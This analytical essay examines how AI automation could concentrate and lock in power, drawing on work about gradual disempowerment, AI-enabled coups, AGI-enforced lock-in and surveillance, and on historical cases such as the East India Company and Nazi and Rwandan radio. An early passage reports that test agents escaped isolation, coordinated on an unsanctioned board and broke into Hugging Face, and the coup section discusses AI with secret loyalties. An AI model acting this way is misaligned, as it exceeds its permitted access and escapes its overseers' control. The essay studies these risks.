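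The analogy is less helpful on permanence. Kuipers calls corporations potentially immortal, but Stross reports that the typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, fell from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20. Individual companies are therefore poor candidates for lock-in, but the pressure to make money outlasts them because their successors face it too.

### When AI replaces the human parts

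Most of the differences Arbital lists between corporations and superintelligent machines depend on companies being made of people, so they shrink as companies automate. A company can't upgrade its employees' brains, but it can replace one AI model with a better one overnight. Automated work also doesn't have to proceed at human speed or depend on staff who might refuse to do it.

Copies of a model can also coordinate in unintended ways. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated in August 2026 and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' cooperation was far from perfect, but a conspiracy of 700 human employees would be hard to assemble and harder to keep secret.

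Some restraints would remain on a company staffed by AI. Its chief executive can still go to prison, and she will probably pay attention to what the company does as long as a court can hold her responsible for it. Rivals and governments can automate too, which preserves the balance of power if they have access to comparable AI. O'Reilly expects AI systems to inherit the objectives of the corporations that build and own them, so the company could pursue much the same goal as before, with fewer limitations.

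### What AI could do by December 2026

When these writers first compared companies with superintelligent machines, such machines were a distant prospect. In 2012, Kuipers thought the risk of a robot takeover was very small. In 2017, Chiang cited a Go program as an impressive recent advance and noted that no robot could walk into a kitchen and scramble eggs.

By late 2026 AI could do a good deal of a company's skilled work. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) estimates the length of the tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. This length was about an hour in March 2025. It is now up to 27 hours for public models and doubles about every 3.6 months. The tasks mostly involve software and have answers that evaluators can check, so the results may not carry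 over to negotiating a merger or running a ministry. A 50% success rate is also too low for many jobs.

AI has solved mathematical problems that people had not. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős made in 1946. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) recounts that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky once imagined a machine that seizes the Earth's resources to build supercomputers for proving that hypothesis. The actual proof didn't require seizing any resources. This doesn't refute Minsky's scenario, which concerns a machine with a single goal that nobody can stop, but it does show that a system can be brilliant at mathematics without having power over anything else.

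Current systems therefore have something like quality superintelligence in a few fields and can work faster than people in many more, but they aren't yet superintelligent in the usual sense. Whether they soon will be depends partly on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which in turn builds better AI. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, considers this an old science-fiction trope and thinks superintelligence would need many further innovations, if it is possible at all. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, is also sceptical. Newport still thinks companies can do harm by trying to build superintelligence.

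### Does catastrophe require superintelligence?

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher, contrasts two ways AI could cause human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. In the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligence causes such a catastrophe abruptly. In the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Small harms add up in stages. Separate AI systems each cause a local problem, such as false news in one place and job losses in another. These problems damage institutions, spread to whatever depends on them, and then amplify each other. For example, one system's error becomes another's input, or a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Each round leaves institutions less able to correct themselves, until they fail under a shock they would once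 have absorbed.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040 in which no single system is superintelligent. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fabricated videos have made people distrust the news, and household devices have given criminals a way into national infrastructure. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Weakened markets crash, disinformation hampers attempts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

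Kasirzadeh answers the objection that humanity has recovered from past collapses of civilisation by arguing that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread, but much weaker evidence that it can become permanent, since most of those economies recovered. Connections also carry vaccines, money and electricity to places that need them. The scenario makes a severe global crisis without superintelligence quite believable, but Kasirzadeh mostly asserts the last step, from crisis to irreversible collapse.

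People who think only superintelligence threatens irreversible harm base their case on that irreversibility. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, told CNN in 2023 that researcher Timnit Gebru's ethical concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. On this view, people can repair an unjust or damaged society as long as they are alive and free to act, but a superintelligence could keep preventing the repair. In Kasirzadeh's account of the decisive hypothesis, each resource the machine acquires makes it better at acquiring the next and harder to stop. The accumulative hypothesis also has feedback loops, but nobody deliberately maintains them. Gradual disempowerment is another slow route to irreversible harm, and it doesn't require a collapse.

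In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They put it in the same category as electricity and the internet, which transformed society but were still "normal" in their sense. They recommend resilience, the ability to cope with whatever goes wrong. They warn, in a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal, because its likely harms would then be those of earlier technologies under capitalism, such as inequality. For example, a rule that allowed only a few approved companies to build advanced AI would give those companies a great deal of power.

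Kasirzadeh would combine the two approaches, with central oversight of the most advanced AI and many separate bodies watching for smaller harms that compound. This is sensible if one is unsure which hypothesis is right, but it doesn't remove the problem that worries Narayanan and Kapoor, because the central overseer would also need oversight. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to their essay, objects that people like the essay's conclusion mainly because they want it to be true, and that the essay understates how much superintelligent AI could change.

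Narayanan has since been more explicit about the limits of this view. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it. In a separate note on Anthropic's figures for how much of its work AI does, he predicts that people will remain necessary for the parts of a job that are hard to specify as tasks. He welcomes this bottleneck because it keeps people involved in enough of the process to stay in control. Fully closed-loop self-improvement could end that involvement, and he considers it a better target for regulation than superintelligence itself.

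Narayanan and his critics can therefore dispute how likely the closed loop is while agreeing that control becomes doubtful once people are no longer part of the process. The economist Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that AI safety discussions should centre on one. The history of companies supports a similar doubt. People have restrained companies largely by putting pressure on the humans inside them, and a company or government could do without many of those humans long before any machine improved itself without help. A superintelligence might make a loss of control permanent by outthinking everyone who tried to reverse it, but a small group of people might do the same with AI that was merely competent and obedient, if it could replace their human helpers.

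## Scenarios in which automation concentrates power and makes it last

A ruler needs helpers to carry out his orders, so he has to keep them content. If he needs enough of them, the cheapest way to do that is to govern well. If AI replaced the helpers, he would lose this reason to govern well, which would affect everyone who benefits from good government.

### Why rulers share

*Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) assumes that rulers want above all to stay in office. A ruler's winning coalition is the group of supporters he can't do without. He draws it from the selectorate, which is everyone who has some chance of becoming influential. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq every adult could vote, but his winning coalition was little more than the Republican Guard and his kinsmen.

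Rulers can spend revenue on public goods, such as schools and fair courts, which benefit everyone, or on private goods, such as bribes and business privileges, which benefit only their coalition of supporters. According to the Harvard Growth Lab talk *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, a ruler has to pay his supporters just enough that they don't defect to a rival.

Suppose a ruler with revenue of 1,000 can either spend it all on a public good worth 20 to each citizen, supporters included, or divide it among the supporters he needs. If he needs 100 supporters, each would get only 10, so they prefer the public good. If he needs 10, each would get 100, so they prefer the money. The switch comes at 50 supporters, where each share is 1,000 / 50 = 20, and it requires no change in how greedy the ruler is.

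The ruler may not have to pay the full 100. Suppose a rival could choose his own coalition of 10 from 1,000 equally suitable people. A supporter who defects to him has a 1 in 100 chance of being chosen, so a promised 100 is worth 1 on average. Even if the rival promises the public good instead, the ruler can outbid him by paying each supporter slightly more than 20, and keep almost 800 for himself. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore expect rulers who depend on few people to steal more.

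Automation could change the calculation in two ways. AI that does the work of officials and soldiers reduces the number of supporters a ruler needs. It may also raise revenue faster than it raises the value of public services. If revenue grows tenfold but the public good becomes only twice as valuable to each citizen, the switch moves from 50 supporters to 250. A ruler with 100 supporters, who used to do best by serving everyone, would now do best by bribing them. (If the public good became ten times as valuable too, the switch would stay at 50.)

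Some empirical evidence supports the theory. *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, compares districts within the country and finds that those with smaller winning coalitions received more maize vouchers and road building, while those with larger ones received better health care and more household electricity. Comparing districts avoids many of the differences between countries that could confuse the result, though roads only loosely fit the definition of a private good. Critics have faulted the statistics in some earlier tests, and the theory's originators accepted part of the criticism.

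According to the theory, a ruler who needs nobody has no political reason to serve the public, and citizens have no means of making him. He might still do so, and because the theory concerns incentives, it doesn't imply that he will be cruel.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply similar reasoning to economies and cultures as well as states. They make six claims:

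1. These systems give people a fair amount of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also indirectly, because the systems need human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward harmful outcomes, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
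5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when companies use their wealth to shape the law.
6. If all of them drift away from what people want, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and eventually even to keep themselves alive.

Automation can concentrate power without anyone intending it. Companies adopt AI because rivals that use it are cheaper and faster, and ministries adopt it because it works around the clock and doesn't take bribes. A student who expects AI to take over translation has little reason to spend years learning to translate. If most students reason this way, the country comes to depend on AI translators sooner than it otherwise would.

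With automation, people lose the protection of being needed. States depend on citizens for taxes, for soldiers and police, and for the officials and judges who apply the law. A government that mistreats its soldiers' families risks losing the soldiers. If taxes from AI companies fund the government, it has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, much like some governments funded by oil. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* argues that the source of revenue also affects whether leaders respond to the threat of revolution by suppressing freedoms such as assembly or by trying to appease people with more public goods.

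This route requires AI that can do most economically important work, including much of policing and soldiering, more cheaply than people can. It doesn't require superintelligence or a sudden jump in ability. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the drift can continue even while every AI system does exactly what its operator asked.

People might stay comfortable as they lose economic power. If human incomes double while the economy grows a hundredfold, people's share of the economy falls from 100 per cent to 2 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues compare this relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose peoples have little influence over the states they live in. In the more extreme case, which they call absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until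 people struggle to afford necessities.

Voters could still use their legal power to tax AI companies and share out the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would shift the burden of supporting people from the economy to the state. Citizens who live on government payments would lose their economic leverage over the government, which would have a great deal over them.

Legal power can protect people whom the economy doesn't need. Most pensioners neither work nor serve in the army, yet democratic governments treat them rather well, largely because they vote. But pensioners live among workers, soldiers and officials who uphold elections and who expect to grow old themselves. If automation put nearly everyone in the pensioners' position, far fewer people would be able to defend anyone else's right to vote.

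Owners of AI companies also depend on customers to buy their products and on courts to protect their property. Kulveit and colleagues expect owners to depend less on human customers as AI systems make more of the economy's purchases. Owners would still need courts, but that need gives power to whoever controls the courts, which may not be the public.

The claim that people's indirect influence matters more than their votes is hard to test, because nobody has ever observed a modern economy or state that didn't need people. Even if all six claims are right, a small group might not end up in power. Kulveit and colleagues think much of the power might pass to AI systems, leaving owners and politicians nominally in charge of processes they can't understand.

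### Coups with few human helpers

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider people who deliberately seize power, who they think are most likely to be heads of state, military officials or leaders of the most advanced AI projects. Automation removes a check on such people when it replaces subordinates who could refuse orders. President Yoon's martial law in South Korea depended on soldiers who could hesitate, whereas a machine stops only if its designers made it do so.

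Davidson and his co-authors identify three risk factors. AI systems that replace staff could be loyal to the head of an institution instead of to the law. They could also have secret loyalties, serving one person while appearing to serve everyone. Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or cyberattack, which would also make it easier for them to give AI systems either kind of loyalty.

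Robots could become loyal to a leader without anyone plotting it. In one of the report's examples, a government facing a dangerous rival hurries to buy robots to replace soldiers. The head of state argues that the robots should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. This gap, like a gap in an employment contract, matters only if he gives an illegal order.

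The report assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. In April 2025 Forethought said all three risk factors depended on AI far more advanced than any that existed then. AI agents have since broken into companies' systems, including Hugging Face's, but holding a country also takes people or machines on the streets. The three factors depend on different levels of AI intelligence. Exclusive access matters most if AI becomes superintelligent, while an obedient army of machines would not have to be more intelligent than human soldiers.

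Rivals catching up would solve only part of the problem. If several companies have equally good AI, none of them has exclusive access to it. But a president who commands all his country's military robots gains just as much control over his own citizens even if a foreign government has equally good robots.

Armed forces are usually cautious about new weapons, and officials, lawyers and journalists would scrutinise any machine that replaced soldiers. Forethought accepts this but expects competition between countries to weaken that caution. It recommends training AI to obey the law, checking it for secret loyalties, buying military systems from several suppliers, and never letting one person direct enough of these systems to stage a coup. If each of three suppliers had an independent 10 per cent chance of selling a secretly disloyal system, the chance of all three doing so would be 0.1 per cent.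 Using several suppliers would not protect against a head of state whom all the systems openly obey.

A determined leader could also remove safeguards on the way to seizing power. Forethought replies that no single person can remove all of them, and that some leaders will never consider a coup unless they see an easy opportunity. Potential helpers also have reason to refuse, because the new ruler can discard them once AI can do their work.

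### Wealth and control of information

Rose Hadshar also wrote 80,000 Hours' profile of extreme power concentration, which includes a scenario without a coup. In 2029 a fictional American company, Apex AI, develops AI that matches human scientists at AI research. Its rivals are only months behind. Fearing China, the US government merges the country's AI projects under a single nine-seat council. Apex gets three of the seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers.

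In one scenario, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue by 2032. When the president proposes blocking a merger between Apex and a competitor, the council's models predict economic collapse, citizens' AI advisers defend the merger, and the proposal fails. By 2035 the executives of the two companies decide most important questions through thousands of slightly slanted recommendations, so they don't need to seize control openly, although they could.

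In this scenario, company executives and allied officials act within the law, but voters, regulators and the press fail to check them because they no longer understand what is happening. Hadshar calls this epistemic interference. Secrecy, biased AI advisers and AI-powered lobbying aimed at individual politicians contribute to it, and so does the speed of change. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. At ten times the usual pace, a four-year term of office would contain 40 years of change. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that having only a day to decide would have led to a much riskier choice.

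Wealth could also make a company or country too powerful to restrain. According to Hadshar, no company currently earns as much as 1 per cent of world output. Suppose one starts at 1 per cent and grows by 30 per cent a year while the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent. It would take about 20 years to match the rest of the world and about 40 to reach 99 per cent of world output. If it doubled in size every year, it would match the rest of the world in about seven years. But if rivals caught up after five years of 30 per cent growth, it would have only about 3 per cent of world output. "Outgrowing the world", as Hadshar calls it, therefore requires either an extraordinary growth rate or a very long lead.

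Hadshar concedes that AI progress might fizzle and that slower developers might catch up. The gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones is therefore an important measure of this risk. People who are powerful today, including voters in democracies, will also fight to keep their power, but Hadshar replies that change may be too fast for them to adapt and that those who stand to gain will try to confuse the rest.

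The scenario seems to support the objection about rivals more than the reply. Apex's competitors nearly catch up, and Apex comes out on top only because the government merges all of them under one council. If the government had left them separate, or put the council under an independent court, power would have had to concentrate some other way. The parts of the scenario that assume less are more believable. For example, slanted advice requires only AI that people trust, not AI that can conduct research.

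Hadshar also considers the argument that concentration of power could be good. A sole AI developer would have no competitive reason to neglect safety, and a sole superpower would have no rival of equal strength to fight. She answers that regulation and international agreements could also reduce those dangers, and that a struggle to become the sole power would make everyone more reckless in the meantime.

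### Fear of dangerous individuals

Technology also gives power to people who had little, such as the lone extortionist with his programming tool. Fear of such people could drive governments to concentrate power. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Banning the materials would not work, and any physics student could rediscover the method.

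He hypothesises that if technology continues to develop, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, the world can't reliably solve problems that need global cooperation, and people have a wide range of motives. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

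Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. He finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 of the world's eight billion people. Persuading half of them to change their minds would still leave more than 4,000, far too many if each could destroy a city. Bostrom therefore thinks the only general defence against a technology that gives individuals this power is preventive policing so thorough that the state can stop an attack while someone is still preparing it.

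Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive, and officers review whatever looks suspicious. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. This route needs the least advanced AI of the four. Bostrom wrote in 2019 that states could probably contain many such threats by making full use of existing technology.

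Frightened governments would build the system, probably with public support, and citizens would lose the ability to organise without their rulers knowing. Bostrom suggests that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public might accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would be 800,000 innocent prisoners. A government that could detain that many people on suspicion could easily include its opponents among them.

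Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and that political progress might end if a harmful ideology captured a world government. He argues that the possibility of such a dangerous technology adds a reason for surveillance, and that a state couldn't build the system in the hours or days between a dangerous discovery and its first use. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true or that the benefits of surveillance outweigh its dangers.

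Narrower measures might be enough. Bostrom mentions checks on laboratory staff and having a few closely monitored companies provide synthetic DNA. Better vaccines and protective equipment would help against a pandemic without requiring surveillance. He replies that such measures cover only the dangers people have foreseen. That is true, but the longer a surveillance system exists, the more likely it is that a despot will gain control of it. If the chance were 1 per cent each year, it would be about 40 per cent over 50 years.

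Governments have already begun to restrict access to AI for security reasons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, shortly after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order shows that a government can quickly decide who may use the best AI, though it falls far short of creating a Panopticon.

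Protecting against dangerous individuals can conflict with protecting against dangerous rulers. MacAskill and Moorhouse want to spread data centres across democratic countries and keep access to the best AI open to many parties, so that no small group can dominate. But wider access also gives more people the means to do harm. Hadshar notes that closer government oversight of AI companies would restrain their executives but could make it easier for officials to seize power. She suggests sharing the most dangerous capabilities only with several trusted bodies, such as legislators and auditors. This works as long as those bodies remain independent of one another.

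### How a concentration of power could last

Earlier concentrations of power ended when the ruler died, stronger rivals emerged or helpers stopped cooperating. To make a concentration of power permanent, AI would have to overcome all three.

Increasing returns would help an incumbent stay ahead of rivals. A company with the best AI can use it to build better AI, and a rich one can buy political influence that makes it richer. But the lead may not last, because the leader can make mistakes and others can copy its discoveries.

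Incumbents can also change the rules for replacing them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues work out which institutions a ruler would choose if he cared only about staying in office. He would want a small winning coalition and a large selectorate, so he would hold rigged elections in which everyone can vote. Each supporter would then know that the ruler could replace him with many others. AI makes this arrangement more secure if machines are among the possible replacements.

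The most durable mechanism would be an institution that AI enforces. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman set out how artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do nearly all the mental work people do, might preserve a set of goals indefinitely. The philosopher William MacAskill summarises their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), using the example of a dominant power that wants to make a constitution permanent:

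1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to want to enforce it.
2. It gives the AGI control of the police and armed forces, or builds military and police machines that obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. It regularly restarts an original copy to check whether the working versions have drifted from their first goals.

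MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. An AGI enforcer doesn't die, and it defects only if its training failed. The remaining threat to such a regime would be a foreign rival, and a power that dominated the whole world would have none. MacAskill thinks a balance of power might also become permanent if technology made defence much easier than attack. Two countries could also use jointly trained AGI to enforce a treaty that neither could later break.

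Rulers wouldn't need all this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a government that can secure its power for ten years and uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The government's chance of lasting depends on how quickly the risk of failure falls. If every step has a 90 per cent chance of success, the government has a 48 per cent chance of completing seven steps, which would take it through 1,270 years, but it will almost certainly lose power eventually. If the risk of failure starts at 10 per cent and halves with every step, the chance of lasting forever is about 81 per cent. Rulers can therefore stay in power forever only if they keep getting better at it, without limit.

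History gives little reason to expect such improvement, since even long-lived regimes fell. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but still comes to rest. Technological surprises, for example, have repeatedly upset established powers, but they would stop once nothing important was left to invent. The comparison shows that past instability needn't continue, but it isn't evidence that anything will stabilize society as surely as friction stops a roulette wheel.

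Another objection, from a reader's comment on Forethought's summary of the work, is that groups that lock in their values will lose to groups that can still change. This is persuasive as long as the groups compete, but much less so under a single world government, or where defence is so easy that a stagnant country can't lose its territory. Lock-in within one country is therefore easier to imagine than lock-in that survives competition with the rest of the world.

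A permanent constitution would also be an incomplete contract. The AGI would have to fill the gaps, and consulting an original copy would show only what that copy thinks. A narrow constitution, like a fixed proxy, might serve even its founders badly. They could avoid this by including an amendment procedure, but the outcome would then be less fixed, at least for whoever controlled the procedure.

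MacAskill counts a society as locked in if its rulers could change course but never will. For everyone else, the effect is the same as if change were impossible. For most of his mechanisms, he assumes that AGI causes explosive technological progress. He personally estimates the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at over one in three.

### What surveyed experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026) is the most recent survey to address these dangers directly. Experts rated 24 risks and placed power centralisation among the five likely to cause the most severe harm in the next five years. They judged that, if business continued as usual, 18 of the risks each had a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. With pragmatic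 countermeasures, only five remained above 10 per cent, including power centralisation as well as inequality and unemployment.

A risk could pass this threshold without changing who governs any country, because a loss of $100 billion is less than a tenth of one per cent of a year's world output. Those figures therefore don't amount to a 10 per cent chance of dictatorship. It is more informative that experts expected ordinary countermeasures to deal with most of the 24 risks but not with these.

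AI researchers emphasise different worries when they can answer in their own words. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 researchers and asked, among other things, "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3 per cent of the 3,718 answers mentioned an existential threat, according to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. A larger group worried about controlling future advanced AI, and a much larger one about how people use AI outside the laboratory. Because respondents were asked for their greatest worry, their answers don't show how likely they think any outcome is. Someone who considers permanent dictatorship quite possible might still worry more about fraud.

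An older survey, from 2023, gave researchers a list of scenarios instead. More than half thought that "substantial" or "extreme" concern was warranted about AI strengthening authoritarian control, and more than half thought the same about AI worsening inequality. The survey's forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, and they varied greatly with the wording of the question. Researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could do every human task by 2047, but gave the same chance for every human occupation only by 2116. Because a change of wording can move a forecast by 69 years, the surveys are better evidence of what experts worry about than of when, or whether, it will happen.

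## Historical evidence from earlier technologies

Companies and governments gained power from new technology long before AI, and in many cases historians know how it ended. The most useful cases are those where a technology changed how many people one decision could affect, or how many people a ruler needed.

### The East India Company

On the last day of 1600, Elizabeth I gave a group of London merchants a monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. The merchants' East India Company aimed to profit by importing spices, and later textiles and tea. For its first century and a half, it held little more than a few coastal settlements.

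The East India Company's directors had a severe principal–agent problem, because a letter to India could take six months, and the reply another six. They also paid badly. Robert Clive, later the Company's most famous commander, started in 1744 as a clerk on £5 a year. To make up for low salaries, the Company let its officers trade within Asia for themselves, which attracted ambitious men but gave them a reason to use the Company's power for private business. In 1717 the Mughal emperor had exempted the Company's goods from customs duties in Bengal. Officers claimed the exemption for their own goods too, and sold passes that extended it to Indian merchants. Both practices deprived the nawab, Bengal's ruler, of revenue.

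That quarrel helped cause a war. At Plassey in 1757, Clive's roughly 3,000 men defeated an army of perhaps 50,000, most of which never fought because Clive had promised to make one of its commanders nawab. The new nawab gave Clive £234,000, or 46,800 times his starting salary. A House of Commons committee later counted more than £2 million in presents to the Company's officers between 1757 and 1765. Each change of nawab brought another round of presents, so the officers had a personal interest in deposing rulers.

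After the Company won again at Buxar in 1764, the emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces, where more than 20 million people lived. The Company could then use taxes collected in Bengal to buy goods there.

The rains then failed in Bengal, and famine followed in 1769–70. According to the Victorian official W. W. Hunter, the East India Company waived less than 5 per cent of the land tax in the worst year and added 10 per cent for the next. Warren Hastings, governor from 1772, estimated that a third of the population had died, which would be up to ten million people. Some later historians think the toll was far lower. Hastings also reported that tax collections in 1771 exceeded those of 1768, because officials had "violently kept up" the revenue. Drought started the famine, and nobody can say precisely how many deaths the Company added. But its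 behaviour is easy to explain, because most of its officers hoped to go home rich within a few years and so had less reason to keep taxpayers alive than a ruler planning to stay for generations.

Technology explains part of the Company's rise. The Company had ocean-going ships, good muskets and fast-firing field guns, and its drilled infantry beat a much larger army at Buxar. But its victory at Plassey depended on a bribe, Indian bankers lent it money, and most of its soldiers were Indian. Rivals could also buy guns and hire instructors. In 1780 the southern state of Mysore, which used iron-cased rockets, destroyed a Company force at Pollilur. The Company's tax revenue was harder to match. It paid for an army that grew from a few thousand men in the 1750s to about 200,000 in the early nineteenth century, and the army's conquests brought in more tax revenue.

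Parliament intervened once the Company needed money. In 1772, with military costs rising and tea unsold, the Company asked the government for a loan. Parliament lent it £1.4 million in 1773 and in return imposed the Regulating Act, which created a governor-general and a supreme court in Calcutta and forbade senior officials to trade privately or accept presents. But the governor-general's council could outvote him, and often did. The India Act of 1784 put the Company's political, military and tax decisions under a Board of Control that included government ministers. The Company also had to ask Parliament to renew its charter every 20 years, and Parliament used these renewals to end the Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and its trading altogether in 1833. In 1858, after much of the Company's Bengal army had rebelled, Parliament transferred the government of India to the Crown.

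Counting from 1765, Parliament took eight years to impose the first serious restraint on the Company, 19 to supervise it effectively and 93 to end its rule. Indians had no vote on these measures and did not govern themselves until 1947, 182 years after 1765. Several million died in another famine in 1876–78, under the Crown. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, Parliament improved the Company's direct alignment with Britain but did much less for its social alignment with the people it ruled.

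### German radio under two masters

Radio allowed one speaker to reach millions of people at once. Germany is an unusually good place to test its political effects because the political content of German broadcasts changed abruptly. Radio there was deliberately apolitical until 1929, when the government introduced news that favoured the republic. The government kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. Hitler took control of radio when he became chancellor on 30 January 1933. Nazi officials then spoke on it 28 times in a five-week election campaign, compared with four times in the previous ten years.

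Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, predicted the strength of the radio signal in 958 districts from the terrain and from the location and power of the transmitters. They then compared how the Nazi vote changed in places with better and worse reception. From these comparisons they estimated what the national result would have been without radio:

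| Election | Slant of radio | Actual Nazi vote | Estimated vote without radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | For the republic | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933 | For the Nazis | 43.9% | 41.0% |

The difference in 1933 is about a quarter of the Nazis' gain since the previous election four months earlier. The Nazis also won votes by arresting Communist leaders and attacking Social Democratic meetings, but this would distort the estimate only if such tactics worked better where reception was good. Reception had no apparent effect on outcomes from before radio became political, which makes it less likely that places with radio already differed from those without it.

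The audience limited what radio could do. In towns with a long history of anti-Semitism, some of them marked by pogroms during the Black Death, Nazi broadcasts increased deportations of Jews, which before 1942 mostly followed denunciations by ordinary Germans. In towns where anti-Semitism had historically been weak, the broadcasts reduced deportations. Adena and colleagues infer that radio changed some people's minds in one direction or the other, because broadcasts that merely signalled that persecution would go unpunished should not have reduced deportations.

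Hitler gained control of German radio only after President Hindenburg appointed him chancellor, so radio did not put him in office, but it did help him win the next election. The previous government had made this easier in the second half of 1932 by placing the regional broadcasters under the Interior Ministry and ordering them to carry a daily "Government Hour". This central control had kept the Nazis off the air, and once in office they used it to keep everyone else off.

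### Radio and the Rwandan genocide

In 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority seized the government and organised the killing of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. A popular station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), called for the extermination of the Tutsi and told listeners that killers would go unpunished. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) used Rwanda's hills to estimate the station's effect.

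The station's founders may have placed its transmitters where they expected support, so simply comparing places with and without reception could mislead. Yanagizawa-Drott instead compared villages within the same commune, a small administrative district, and adjusted for their altitude and distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception depended largely on whether a hill happened to block the signal. The data covered 1,065 villages and about 509,000 prosecutions for violence, 77,000 of them for organised violence, mostly by militias.

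A one-standard-deviation increase in RTLM coverage was associated with 12–13 per cent more participants in the genocide. A second station that did not incite genocide had no such effect. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 participants, a tenth of the total, to RTLM. The share is higher for militias, at 22,000 of 77,000 participants. Reception in their own village led 6,000 of these people to join, and reception in nearby villages led the other 16,000. This fits interviews with perpetrators, which suggest that radio persuaded a limited number of local leaders, who then recruited others face to face.

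The main challenge comes from *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (Danning 2018), which points out that reception is only a proxy for listening. In the median village the signal covered a tenth of the land, but people carried radios to hillside fields, where reception was better, and gathered to listen together. One militia member spent his mornings listening to the radio on the roof of his shop, then told people what he had heard. Danning also tested whether reception helps to predict violence. Yanagizawa-Drott's model picks the more violent of two randomly chosen villages 64.4 per cent of the time with the radio data and 64.5 per cent of the time without it.

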